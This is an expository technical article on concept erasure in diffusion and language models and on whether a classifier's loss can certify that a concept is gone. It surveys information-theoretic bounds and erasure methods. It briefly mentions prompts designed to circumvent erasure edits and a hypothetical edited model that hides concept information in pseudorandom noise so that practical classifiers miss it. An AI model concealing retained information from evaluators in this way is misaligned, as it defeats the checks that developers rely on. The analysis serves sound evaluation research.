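# Measuring how much of a concept remains in a generative model by the loss of a concept classifier, and whether the measure can certify removal

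## What is being measured, and what could "removed" mean?

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, or prompt. Developers train these models on captioned images from across the web, too many to filter carefully, so the trained models can produce a lot of unwanted content. *VisualErase* (2026) lists copyrighted artistic styles, recognizable people and explicit content as examples. Concept erasure means editing a trained model so that it no longer produces or represents one chosen concept. A concept is any kind of content a model can produce or represent, such as an object, a face, a style or a subject of knowledge.

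Anyone who makes such an edit needs a way to tell whether it worked. In *FADE*, an erasure method built around a classifier, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) propose training the classifier to guess, from the edited model's outputs alone, whether the prompt asked for the concept. If the classifier fails, the tester takes that as a sign that the information about the concept is gone.

### From a prompt and noise to an image

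Most research on erasure concerns diffusion models. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe them as a pair of opposite processes. One adds random noise to a training picture, little by little, until only noise is left. The other, which the network has to learn, turns noise back into a picture. During training the network receives a partly noised picture, along with a number for how far the noising has gone, and predicts the noise in the picture. The training loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise that was actually added. Once the network predicts well, it can start from pure noise, remove some of the predicted noise at each step, and arrive at a new picture. The rough layout emerges first and the fine detail last.

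Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, greatly reduced the computation this procedure needs by running it on a compressed version of the picture, the latent. A separate network turns the final latent into a full image. A text encoder converts the words of the prompt into lists of numbers, and cross-attention layers use these to update each part of the half-finished picture according to the words relevant to it. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in much erasure research, follows this design, and *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) outlines current models in the same way.

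One further device matters for erasure. At each step the network can make two noise predictions, one with the prompt y and one with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampling procedure then exaggerates the difference between them:

ε(z, ∅, t) + α [ε(z, y, t) − ε(z, ∅, t)], with α greater than 1.

Here z is the current latent, t is the step, and ε is the network's prediction. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, pushes the picture harder towards what the prompt describes.

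Because the starting noise is random, a prompt determines a probability distribution over pictures rather than a single picture. A claim that an edited model "no longer draws airplanes" is therefore a claim about probabilities, and a tester who looks at five hundred images sees only a sample from that distribution.

### Erasing a concept, and why people want proof

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, list three ways to keep a model from producing a concept: take it out of the training data, filter the prompts or the outputs, or edit the trained model. Early experience with Stable Diffusion explains the interest in editing. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) recount in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that the first version came with a filter for sexual images, but users could switch it off because the code and the weights (the network's learned numbers)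 were public. For version 2.0 the developers cleaned the training data and trained again, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. Gandikota and colleagues then ran 4,703 test prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, a reduction of about half.

Gandikota and colleagues' own method uses guidance in reverse. It trains a copy of the network to predict, when the prompt names the unwanted concept, what the original would predict with the sign of the bracket above flipped. This steers the picture away from the concept. The edit can aim for two kinds of removal, depending on which layers the training changes. Changing only the cross-attention layers suppresses an artist's style when the prompt names the artist and leaves neighbouring styles mostly alone. Changing the other layers suppresses the concept more widely, and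 they recommend this for nudity because it should disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The demand for proof of removal comes partly from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), machine-learning researchers often read the article as applying to trained models as well as datasets, though lawyers still dispute that reading. A database administrator can delete a row and show that it is missing, but nobody can point to where a network's weights store a person's face. A developer who claims to have removed it therefore needs another kind of evidence.

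Copyright raises the same difficulty, and courts have not agreed on what a model contains. In November 2025 the High Court of England and Wales found no infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs inside Stable Diffusion, reasoning that the weights represent learned patterns and do not store the works. Mondaq's *AI And Copyright* reports that a Munich court found the same month that OpenAI's language models did contain the lyrics of German songs in reproducible form. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty says it dropped a claim about Stable Diffusion's outputs because the developer, Stability AI, agreed to block the prompts in question. Blocking prompts need not change the model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains that Getty has since gone to the Court of Appeal. Clough's *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios'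 AI Infringement Suit* (2026) reports that a US federal judge signalled in November 2026 that he was inclined to let three film studios argue that the image company Midjourney encouraged its users to generate infringing pictures. Some of these disputes concern what the model contains and others concern what it produces, and evidence about one may be of little use for the other.

With harmful content, the concern is more practical. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add filters and keep improving them. A company that publishes the weights can't enforce filters on other people's copies, so it has to know before release whether the edit reliably stops the model from producing the content.

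### The airplane example

Suppose a developer has edited a model to erase "airplane". A tester writes pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they name the airplane: "a photo of an airplane" and "a photo of an object", or "an airplane in the sky" and "a photo of the sky". For each trial, the tester picks a pair, tosses a fair coin to choose one of its two prompts, and generates one image, the output X. The concept label C is 1 if the prompt named the airplane and 0 if it did not, regardless of what the image shows.

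Entropy measures how uncertain a quantity is. For the label it is

H(C) = −P(C=1) log₂ P(C=1) − P(C=0) log₂ P(C=0),

which for a fair coin comes to exactly 1 bit. With a coin that lands heads nine times in ten it would be about 0.47 bits, since a guesser who always said heads would usually be right.

Seeing the image may reduce this uncertainty. Write H(C|X) for the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once the image is known. The mutual information between label and image is the reduction:

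I(C;X) = H(C) − H(C|X).

Before the edit, an ideal model draws an airplane whenever the prompt asks for one and never otherwise. The image then determines the label, so I(C;X) is 1 bit. If the images have the same distribution whichever prompt the coin selected, I(C;X) is 0.

Most edits would fall somewhere in between. For example, an edited model might still draw an airplane in one out of five images when the prompt names it, never draw one for the neutral prompts, and otherwise produce the same kinds of images in both cases. One image in ten across the whole test would then show an airplane, and its label would be certain. For the other nine in ten, the chance that the prompt named an airplane is 4/9, which leaves 0.99 bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty over all images is 0.89 bits, so the mutual information is only about 0.11 bits, even though the model still draws an airplane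 for one in five prompts that request it.

To estimate such a quantity from real images, the tester trains a classifier: a network that takes an image and returns a probability q that the label is 1. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. A classifier that says 0.5 every time has a loss of 1 bit. One that says 0.99 and is right pays about 0.01 bits for that image; if it is wrong it pays 6.6. (Many papers use natural logarithms, in which case the coin-flip value is 0.693 instead of 1.)

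The Bayes-optimal classifier is the best one possible for a given pair of image distributions. With a fair coin it returns

q(x) = P(x|C=1) / [P(x|C=1) + P(x|C=0)],

the share of the image's total probability that comes from the airplane prompts. In the half-successful edit above it answers 1 for any image with an airplane and 4/9 for any other. If it has to commit itself to a yes or a no, it is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and this unavoidable error rate is the Bayes error. For real photographs nobody can write down the two distributions, so a trained network has to stand in for the ideal classifier.

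When the two distributions are identical, the formula gives 0.5 for every image, and no classifier can do better than chance. Fu and colleagues reason in the other direction and count a concept as erased once their trained classifier outputs about 0.5 for both kinds of prompt.

### Four meanings of "removed"

There is no agreed standard for what an erasure should accomplish. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, found that early papers asked only for the concept to be absent when the prompt supplied it, while later ones asked for a low probability of any output related to it, whatever the prompt. At least four different claims go by the name of removal:

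- (a) The outputs no longer depend on whether the prompt names the concept.
- (b) The concept no longer appears in the outputs.
- (c) No input, and no brief retraining, brings the concept back.
- (d) The model behaves like one that never trained on the concept.

Claim (a) compares two groups of images. In the airplane test, it holds when P(X|C=1) equals P(X|C=0), whatever the images show. Claim (b) is about what the images show. Checking it requires a person or detector that can recognise an airplane, and recognising a style or a likeness is harder than it sounds. Feng and colleagues assume an ideal detector in their definition. Claim (b) also has to cover prompts that bring in the concept without naming it. For example, after an existing method had erased "Van Gogh style" from a model, Fuchi and Takagi prompted it for a painting of a starry night and got a picture in Van Gogh's style.

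The two claims can also require different results from the same edit. Fuchi and Takagi suggest that a model with Elon Musk erased should ideally respond to "a photo of Elon Musk" with a photo of someone else. That would satisfy (b), but whether it satisfies (a) depends on the neutral prompt in the pair. The two groups of images could match if the neutral prompt is "a photo of a person", but if it is "a photo of an object", a classifier could tell them apart just by detecting a face.

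Claim (c) is about what the model could still do if someone tried to bring the concept back. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) asks whether an edited model has lost its knowledge of a concept or merely avoids it, and points out that ordinary outputs are a poor guide. A diffusion model returns a coherent picture even when given a string of random letters, so a coherent picture with no airplane in it could come from a model that can no longer make sense of the word "airplane" or from one that has learned to avoid drawing airplanes. To separate the two cases, a tester has to search for unusual inputs that still produce an airplane, or give the model a half-finished airplane and see whether it completes the drawing. Retraining is a harsher test, but it has to be brief, because any image model will learn to draw airplanes if it sees enough of them. For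 the same reason, fast relearning is evidence of leftover knowledge only in comparison with a model that started without any.

That comparison leads to (d). Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often treat retraining from scratch, without the unwanted data, as the "gold standard" of unlearning. This makes sense for a particular photograph, but for a concept, somebody has to decide which pictures count. In their example, a developer trying to remove Spiderman could leave out every copyrighted image of the character and still have thousands of people in Halloween costumes in the data, or could discard anything with comic books or spiders in it and lose much else. Airplanes would be no easier, since the developer would have to decide whether toy planes, airports and views from cabin windows count. A retrained model may also reconstruct the concept from the remaining data. Feng and colleagues,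 writing about the removal of individual samples, reject retraining as a yardstick for generative models for this reason, and also because of its cost and because separate training runs produce different models.

The classifier's loss directly tests only claim (a). Its label comes from the prompt, so it measures how much the images reveal about what the prompt asked for, and only for the prompts in the test. The measurement does not involve checking the images for airplanes, searching for inputs that might bring them back, or comparing the model with one never trained on them. Fu and colleagues define concept erasure as a state in which the model no longer generates the concept in response to any prompt. That is the broadest form of claim (b), but the quantity they propose to measure concerns claim (a).

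## How does a classifier's loss measure information about a concept?

The mutual information I(C;X) is zero exactly when claim (a) holds. Fu and colleagues use it to measure how much of a concept remains, as does a similar proposal, *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025). No one can calculate it directly for a real image model, but the average loss of a trained classifier is easy to measure and has an exact relationship to I(C;X).

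### From loss to information

Take a single image x. Let p be the true probability, given this image, that the prompt named the airplane (the posterior probability), and let q be the probability that the classifier returns. Over many trials that happened to produce this image, the classifier's average loss would be

−p log₂ q − (1−p) log₂(1−q).

Write h(p) for the entropy of a label that is 1 with probability p, given by the same formula as H(C). Adding and subtracting h(p) splits the loss into two parts:

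h(p) + [p log₂(p/q) + (1−p) log₂((1−p)/(1−q))].

The h(p) part is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew the true posterior. The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Averaging over all images gives

loss(q) = H(C|X) + average KL divergence between the true posterior and q.

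Subtracting each side from H(C) then gives

H(C) − loss(q) = I(C;X) − average KL divergence.

Since the divergence is never negative, H(C) − loss(q) is at most I(C;X). The two are equal only when the classifier is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it returns the true posterior for every image the model can produce.

With a fair coin, H(C) is 1 bit, so the lower bound on the information is 1 minus the loss. In the earlier example of the half-successful edit, the model still draws an airplane for one in five airplane prompts, and the true information is 0.108 bits. A classifier that returns 0.9 for images with an airplane and 0.5 for all others has a loss of 0.915 bits, so the images carry at least 0.085 bits. A classifier that returns 0.5 for everything has a loss of 1 bit, which gives a lower bound of zero, and that bound holds for any set of images.

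The measure is therefore much better at showing that information is present than at showing that it is absent. If any classifier achieves a loss of 0.2 bits, the images contain at least 0.8 bits about the prompt, regardless of how the tester found the classifier or how it works. If the loss is 0.99 bits, the information could be anywhere from 0.01 bits to 1 bit. The tester has to measure the loss on images that weren't used to train the classifier, because a large network can memorise the labels of its training images and reach a low loss on them even when the images reveal nothing about the prompt. The average over a finite set of test images also has some sampling error.

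### What a high loss can mean

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, break the loss down further. Write S for the number that the classifier returns. Their result for the cross-entropy loss, in the notation used here, is

loss = miscalibration + I(C;X|S) + H(C|X).

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 70% of the images to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 came from airplane prompts. The miscalibration term is the average KL divergence between the actual frequencies and the classifier's probabilities. The middle term is the information about the label that the image contains but S does not. Only the last term depends on the images alone, and it is the one the tester wants to measure.

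Their example shows how large the middle term can be. Two kinds of input are equally common, and the true posterior is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other. A classifier that returns 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, since half of all the labels are 1. The inputs carry 0.53 bits of information about the label, but the classifier discards all of it, so its loss is 1 bit. In an erasure test, outputs of 0.5 for every image could come from this classifier or from a perfect erasure, and checking the calibration would not distinguish the two.

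### Information that a given classifier can use

If the loss depends on the classifier as well as on the images, one response is to include the classifier in the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by choosing a family V of allowed classifiers, such as all networks of a particular design. Let H_V(C|X) be the lowest expected loss that classifiers in V can achieve when they see the image, and H_V(C) the lowest they can achieve without it. (Strictly, each is the greatest lower bound, since the family may approach a value without reaching it.) The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

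I_V(X→C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C|X).

The only condition on the family V is that, for any probability one of its classifiers can return, V also contains a classifier that returns that probability for every image. Because a classifier can then ignore the image, seeing it can't make the best prediction worse, and the usable information is never negative. It is zero whenever image and label are independent. If V contains every possible function, the usable information equals the ordinary mutual information.

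For a fair coin, and a family that includes the constant answer 0.5, the quantities fall in a fixed order. For any classifier q in V,

1 − loss(q) ≤ I_V(X→C) ≤ I(C;X).

A gap on the left means that training has not found the best classifier in the family, and a gap on the right means that even the best one can't extract all the information about the concept. Enlarging the family can raise the middle quantity but cannot lower it, so any statement about usable information must specify the family.

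Mutual information can be at its maximum when usable information is almost zero. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's sense, the messages contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. With RSA encryption and a known public key, the encrypted text completely determines the plain text, so both have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. But a program that analyses ordinary language would get almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although by the data processing inequality no computation on a message can increase its mutual information with something else.

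The same thing could happen with images, at least in principle. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of apparently random digits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an observer with realistic computing power and no access to the seed can't distinguish a strong generator's output from true randomness. Such generators are only conjectured to exist, though modern cryptography depends on them. Suppose an edited model added faint noise to all its images, taking the noise from a pseudorandom generator with a fresh seed after an airplane prompt and from a truly random source after a neutral one. Someone able to try every seed could identify the prompt almost every time, so the images would contain close to 1 bit of information about the prompt. Yet every practical classifier would have a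 loss of about 1 bit. Ordinary erasure methods are unlikely to produce this by accident, but the example rules out any general proof that information is absent whenever practical classifiers fail to find it.

Ordinary classifiers can also miss information about a concept. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) point out in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that a linear classifier can extract very little from a representation that encodes the label in a strongly non-linear way. Xu and colleagues found a similar problem among neural networks. Using three datasets about people, they trained features from which a network of one design could not predict a sensitive attribute such as race or gender. When they tried networks of other designs on the same features, those networks usually recovered more information about the attribute than the original design did.

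An advantage of fixing the family is that usable information comes with a guarantee about estimation, which mutual information between high-dimensional quantities generally lacks. Xu and colleagues prove that if the logarithms of the classifier's probabilities stay between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ an estimate from N examples is off by no more than

4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N),

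where R measures how easily the family can fit random noise in N examples. For many families R also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The guarantee is loose at the scale that matters here. For a classifier that keeps its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, B is 6.6 bits. With 10,000 images and 95 per cent confidence, the second term alone comes to 0.36 bits, more than three times the information in the half-successful edit. Bringing that term down to 0.01 bits would take about 13 million images.

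The guarantee also assumes that the tester finds the classifier in V that fits the sample best. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) use the measure in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* to study how product listings influence AI shopping agents. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee finding the best classifier when the networks are large, and they assume that their trained model is the best one. Finzi and colleagues make a related objection to the definition itself, which limits the computation a classifier may use when it runs but not the computation needed to find it. The best classifier in the family may therefore be one that no realistic amount of training would reach. In an erasure test, a single training run thus cannot establish even a claim like "this family of networks can extract no more than 0.01 bits".

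Frey and Ethayarajh also describe a version of the measure for individual examples. When a fair coin decides the label, an image's score is 1 + log₂ of the probability that the best classifier gives to the true label. An image scores 0.99 bits if that probability is 0.99, zero if it is 0.5, and −5.6 bits if it is 0.01. The average over all images is the usable information. A tester can use the individual scores to find the images that reveal the prompt and then look at what they show.

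### Accuracy, distance and information

Many papers report a classifier's accuracy instead of its loss. For a fair coin, the best possible accuracy is directly related to the distance between the two distributions of images. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. That event turns out to be the set A of images that are more likely after an airplane prompt than after a neutral one, so

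TV = P(A|C=1) − P(A|C=0).

The best guesser answers "airplane prompt" for images in A and "neutral prompt" for the rest. It is wrong when a neutral prompt gives an image in A or an airplane prompt gives an image outside it, so the Bayes error is

e = ½ P(A|C=0) + ½ [1 − P(A|C=1)] = ½ (1 − TV),

and therefore TV = 1 − 2e.

The Bayes error does not determine the information exactly, but it does confine it to a range:

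1 − h(e) ≤ I(C;X) ≤ 1 − 2e.

Hu and Xing (2013), in *A New Approach of Deriving Bounds between Entropy and Error*, credit the left side to Robert Fano (1952) and the right side to Kovalevskij (1965), which several others later found independently. They state the bounds in terms of the remaining uncertainty, H(C|X), and subtracting each term from 1 bit gives the form above.

Both sides follow from the shape of the entropy curve. For each image, let r be the chance that the best guess is wrong. Then r lies between 0 and ½, and its average over all images is e. The remaining uncertainty about the concept given the image is h(r), so H(C|X) is the average of h(r).

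- **Left side.** The curve h bends downwards, so the average of h(r) is at most h of the average, which is h(e). Hence I(C;X) is at least 1 − h(e).
- **Right side.** Between r = 0 and r = ½ the curve lies on or above the straight line joining its endpoints, so h(r) is at least 2r. The average of h(r) is then at least 2e, and I(C;X) is at most 1 − 2e.

Suppose the best possible classifier is right 55 per cent of the time, so e = 0.45. The total variation distance is then 0.1, and the information lies between 0.007 and 0.1 bits. Both bounds can be reached, and the upper is almost fourteen times the lower.

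At the low end, an edited model might never draw an airplane, but the word "airplane" in a prompt might still slightly affect the colours. If 55 per cent of images have a bluish tint after airplane prompts and 45 per cent do after neutral prompts, and the images are otherwise the same, then each image shifts the probability that it came from an airplane prompt only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.55 or 0.45. The information is 0.007 bits.

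The information is at the top of its range when nine images in ten reveal nothing about the label and the tenth reveals it completely. This happens, for example, if one in ten airplane prompts gives an airplane and one in ten neutral prompts gives a vase that never appears after an airplane prompt. The best guesser is always right about the airplanes and vases and has to guess at random for the rest, so it is again right 55 per cent of the time, and the information is 0.1 bits. In a more natural case, one airplane prompt in ten gives an airplane and nothing else distinguishes the two groups. The accuracy and the total variation distance are the same, but the information is 0.052 bits, between the two extremes.

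If neutral prompts never produce an airplane, the information in bits limits how often airplane prompts do. Let t be the share of airplane prompts that produce one. Airplanes then make up t/2 of all the test images, and each removes the full bit of uncertainty about C, so I(C;X) is at least t/2 and t is at most twice the information. This is useful only if the tester has an upper limit on the information, which a classifier's loss does not provide. Fewer bits also don't necessarily mean fewer airplanes. A model that draws an airplane for one airplane prompt in a hundred, and is otherwise unaffected by the word, has 0.005 bits of information, less than the model with the tint and no airplanes.

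Fu and colleagues write that if their discriminator can't exceed 55 per cent accuracy, the total variation distance is at most 0.1, so the chance of the concept appearing can differ by at most 0.1 between the two kinds of prompt. That is correct for the Bayes-optimal classifier. But if a trained classifier has an error of 0.45, the Bayes error is 0.45 or lower, so the total variation distance is *at least* 0.1 and the information is at least 0.007 bits.

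It also matters that the labels come from a fair coin. Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, study computer systems that may leak secrets through observable behaviour such as the timing of a server's replies. One of their methods estimates the information from a classifier's error rate by taking the midpoint between the two bounds, and they show that it gives false alarms when the labels are unbalanced. If 30 per cent of the labels are 1 and the system leaks nothing, the best guesser always answers 0 and is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The bounds are then 0 and 0.28 bits, so the method estimates a leak of 0.14 bits when the true value is 0.

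### Why loss and accuracy can disagree

Accuracy depends only on whether the classifier's predicted probability is above or below 0.5, while the loss depends on the probability itself and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Two classifiers that make identical guesses can therefore have very different losses, and a classifier can look useless by one measure even when the other shows that it has learned something about the concept. The table gives four examples, all with a fair coin.

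| Classifier | Accuracy | Loss (bits) | 1 − loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 0.99 for its chosen label and is right 80% of the time | 80% | 1.34 | −0.34 |
| Makes the same guesses but returns 0.80 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Always right, but returns only 0.51 for the true label | 100% | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Half-successful edit: returns 0.99 for images with an airplane and 0.60 for all others | 50% | 0.96 | 0.04 |

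The classifier in the top row is overconfident. Its loss is worse than that of a coin flip, so a tester who took a high loss as a sign of successful erasure would pass the model. The same guesses with less extreme probabilities prove that the images contain at least 0.28 bits of information. In the third row, the images contain the full bit and the accuracy shows it, but the loss is close to chance because the classifier's probabilities are too close to 50 per cent. In the bottom row, the classifier guesses "airplane prompt" for every image, so its accuracy is exactly 50 per cent, but its loss is better than chance, which shows that it can tell some of the images apart.

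A common repair is to adjust the probabilities after training, using a separate set of images. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into a calibration error, which the best possible adjustment would remove, and a refinement error, which would remain. One simple adjustment, temperature scaling, multiplies the logarithms of the classifier's probabilities by a constant, then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1. A constant of about 0.30 turns the 0.99 of the top row into the 0.80 of the row below it, without changing any guess. Temperature scaling can't fix the bottom row, because it never moves a probability across 0.5. Fixing that row takes an additional constant that shifts all the probabilities in one direction.

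These adjustments are legitimate in an erasure test. An adjusted classifier is still a classifier, so 1 minus its loss on fresh images is still a lower bound on the information, and often a much tighter one. But no adjustment can recover information that the classifier has discarded. For example, if the classifier returns 0.5 for every image, its adjusted output will also be the same for every image.

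Testers have to calculate the loss from the true labels. Gupta and colleagues' main method estimates the information as the label's entropy minus the classifier's loss, but their formula replaces the loss with the average entropy of the classifier's own output. The two are equal if the classifier is calibrated. If it isn't, the estimate may not be a lower bound. For example, if a classifier returned 0.99 for bright images and 0.01 for dark ones, and brightness had nothing to do with the prompt, the formula would give 0.92 bits. The classifier's loss on the true labels would be 3.3 bits, which is more than the label's entropy and so gives no evidence of any information. Gupta and colleagues recalibrate their classifiers partly for this reason, but their results depend on the calibration method. On balanced synthetic data with a known amount of information and no noise, their best combination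 of classifier and calibration method had an average error of about 0.3 per cent of the label's entropy. At a noise level of 50 per cent, its error rose to 21 per cent, while two other ways of calibrating the same classifier gave about 7 per cent. These datasets had between 2 and 20 input variables, far fewer than an image has pixels.

The result also depends on when the tester stops training the classifier. Berta and colleagues tracked both kinds of error while training an image classifier and found that they reached their lowest points at different times. As training goes on, a network often becomes overconfident while still getting better at telling the classes apart, so the total loss can rise even as the network extracts more information. Berta and colleagues recommend stopping when the loss after temperature scaling is lowest, which gave lower final losses in most of their tests. A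 tester who stops when the raw loss is lowest may end up with a weaker classifier and so understate how much the images reveal.

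## Can the generative model serve as its own concept classifier?

A trained classifier may fall short of the best possible one, and its loss does not show by how much. One way around this is to take the classifier from the generative model itself. By Bayes' rule,

log p(c|x) = log p(x|c) − log p(x) + log p(c),

where p(x|c) is the probability that the model produces output x when the prompt names concept c, and p(x) is the probability that it produces x from an empty prompt. The last term is the same for every output. A model that can score an output with and without the concept in the prompt therefore already contains a classifier. If a picture is 90 times as likely after "airplane" as after an empty prompt, its score, log₂ p(x|c) − log₂ p(x), is 6.5 bits.

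In the airplane test, the Bayes-optimal classifier depends only on the difference log p(x|C=1) − log p(x|C=0). If the model's probabilities were exact, the tester would have the ideal classifier for that model's outputs without training anything. Language models come close, because they assign an exact probability to any text, and their outputs follow those probabilities as long as the tester doesn't alter the probabilities when sampling. Diffusion models only predict noise, so the tester has to estimate the probabilities.

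### Three erasure methods built on this classifier

Erased Stable Diffusion, the 2023 method that uses guidance in reverse, comes from this formula. Gandikota and colleagues wanted the edited model to have the distribution

p_edit(x) ∝ p_orig(x) / p_orig(c|x)^η.

This divides each picture's probability by the original model's own estimate that the picture belongs to the concept, with η setting the strength. A diffusion model can't carry out the division on whole pictures, but its noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log probability. Taking logarithms and gradients, and replacing p(c|x) by Bayes' rule, gives the training target

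ε_edit(z, c, t) ← ε_orig(z, ∅, t) − η [ε_orig(z, c, t) − ε_orig(z, ∅, t)].

Suppose the original model produces an airplane in 90 per cent of pictures when prompted for one and in 1 per cent when the prompt is empty. With η = 1, the formula divides the weight of airplane pictures by 90 and the weight of all other pictures by about 0.1. Airplanes would then appear in about one picture in 88,000.

Real edits fall well short of that. Gandikota and colleagues made ten edited models, each with one object class erased, and generated 500 pictures per class. An image classifier recognised the erased object in 13 per cent of pictures on average, down from 78 per cent. French horns almost disappeared, but the classifier still recognised churches in 54 per cent of pictures. In some of those pictures, the edit had removed the crosses but left the building. Recognition of the other nine classes fell from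 78 to 63 per cent. A larger η removes more of the concept but also does more damage to unrelated ones. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the reduction in nudity from 83 to 92 per cent, while the loss of accuracy on unrelated objects grew from 7 to 34 per cent.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models*, start from the classifier of the edited model instead. They want log p_edit(c|x) to be low, on average, for the pictures that the edited model draws when asked for the concept. Bayes' rule brings in p_edit(x), the edited model's unprompted distribution, which they replace with the original model's on the assumption that the edit barely changes the weights. Apart from a constant, the average then becomes

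KL( p_edit(x|c) ‖ p_orig(x|∅) ).

This is zero when the edited model responds to "airplane" exactly as the original responded to an empty prompt. Besides simplifying the calculation, the replacement keeps the target fixed. With p_edit in both places, the model could also reach zero by changing what it draws for the empty prompt. But the fixed target includes some airplanes. In the example above, a model that scored zero would still draw an airplane in 1 per cent of pictures, compared with one in 88,000 for Erased Stable Diffusion's target. For a concept as common as "person", much more would remain.

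Zhang and colleagues make the divergence computable by deriving an upper bound on it. They start both models from the same random noise, give the edited one the concept prompt and the original an empty prompt, and take the squared difference between the finished pictures. A second term penalises changes to pictures of other things. The training switches off neurons instead of adjusting weights.

They tested the method on FLUX, an image model with 12 billion parameters. A vision-language model detected the erased guns, knives and drugs in 43 per cent of pictures and the erased film and comic characters in 10 per cent, both down from 100 per cent. The rates were 78 and 81 per cent with Erased Stable Diffusion, another erasure method, adapted to FLUX. Erasing nudity reduced its detection rate on ordinary prompts from 64 to 4 per cent, but the rate was as high as 19 per cent on prompts that other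 researchers had designed to get around such edits.

The same approach works for text. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, present a method called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which compares two descriptions of the writer. One, c₋, says that the text comes from an expert in, say, bioweapons, and the other, c₊, that it comes from a novice. The target is

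p_edit(x) ∝ p_orig(x) [p_orig(x|c₊) / p_orig(x|c₋)]^η.

Applied one word at a time, this makes a word less likely if an expert would be more likely than a novice to write it. The original model is used to calculate all the probabilities, and training adjusts a small add-on to the early layers until the edited model matches the resulting probabilities.

The main test used four-option multiple-choice questions about biological hazards, so guessing gives 25 per cent. Accuracy fell from 64 to 30 per cent for Zephyr-7B, a small model, and from 83 to 33 per cent for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. The larger model's score on a general knowledge test dropped only from 81 to 78. Gandikota and colleagues call the results on biological hazards near-random, though 33 per cent is eight points above guessing. They also warn that the edited models could retain harmful knowledge that their measurements miss, which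 could create a false sense of security.

### Mutual information from noise predictions

For diffusion models, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, show how to get from noise predictions to information. Let λ be the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, x_λ the picture x with noise added at that level, ε the added noise, and ε̂ the best possible prediction of it. Then

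−log p(x) = ½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x_λ)‖² dλ + constant.

A picture is thus more probable the more accurately the model can predict the noise added to it. The same equation holds with a prompt y, and subtracting one from the other gives the classifier's score:

log p(x|y) − log p(x) = ½ ∫ E[ ‖ε − ε̂(x_λ)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂(x_λ|y)‖² ] dλ.

The prompt counts as informative about a picture to the extent that it reduces the error. On average over matching pictures and prompts, this simplifies to

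I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ E‖ε̂(x_λ) − ε̂(x_λ|y)‖² dλ.

The result is in nats, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. The formula squares the gap between the prompted and unprompted predictions. Classifier-free guidance amplifies this gap, but the formula describes the model without that amplification. Gandikota and colleagues used a guidance factor of 7.5 in their nudity tests, so a small remaining gap may affect the pictures people generate much more than the formula suggests.

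The formula is exact only for the best possible predictions. A trained network makes errors both with and without the prompt, and these enter the estimate with opposite signs, so Kong and colleagues can't guarantee that their estimate is either an upper or a lower bound. In this respect, their estimate is weaker evidence than the loss of a separately trained classifier, which gives a lower bound.

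Their examples also show that the gap can miss an object that is plainly in the picture. In one photograph, the word "airplane" carried almost no information once the caption included "turboprop", because the rest of the caption already implied an airplane. In another case, removing "bed" from the description of a woman in a hospital left the bed in the picture.

### Erasing a concept by minimising the information

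*Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns the formula into an erasure method. The edited model generates an image, and a frozen copy of the original model makes predictions for that image with and without the prompt. Training would then adjust the edited model to reduce the gap between the two predictions.

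Doing this directly requires working backwards through both networks, which is too expensive. Cheng and colleagues drop the costliest factor in the gradient and show that the remaining expression corresponds to minimising a KL divergence between the original's unprompted and prompted distributions. Many solutions would satisfy this, so they choose the one they consider closest to the original model's behaviour, its unprompted distribution. The final loss is simple:

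E‖ε_edit(x_t, c) − ε_orig(x_t, ∅)‖².

It trains the edited model, when given the concept prompt, to predict the noise that the original would predict with no prompt. It shares Zhang and colleagues' target but makes the comparison at individual noise levels instead of on finished pictures.

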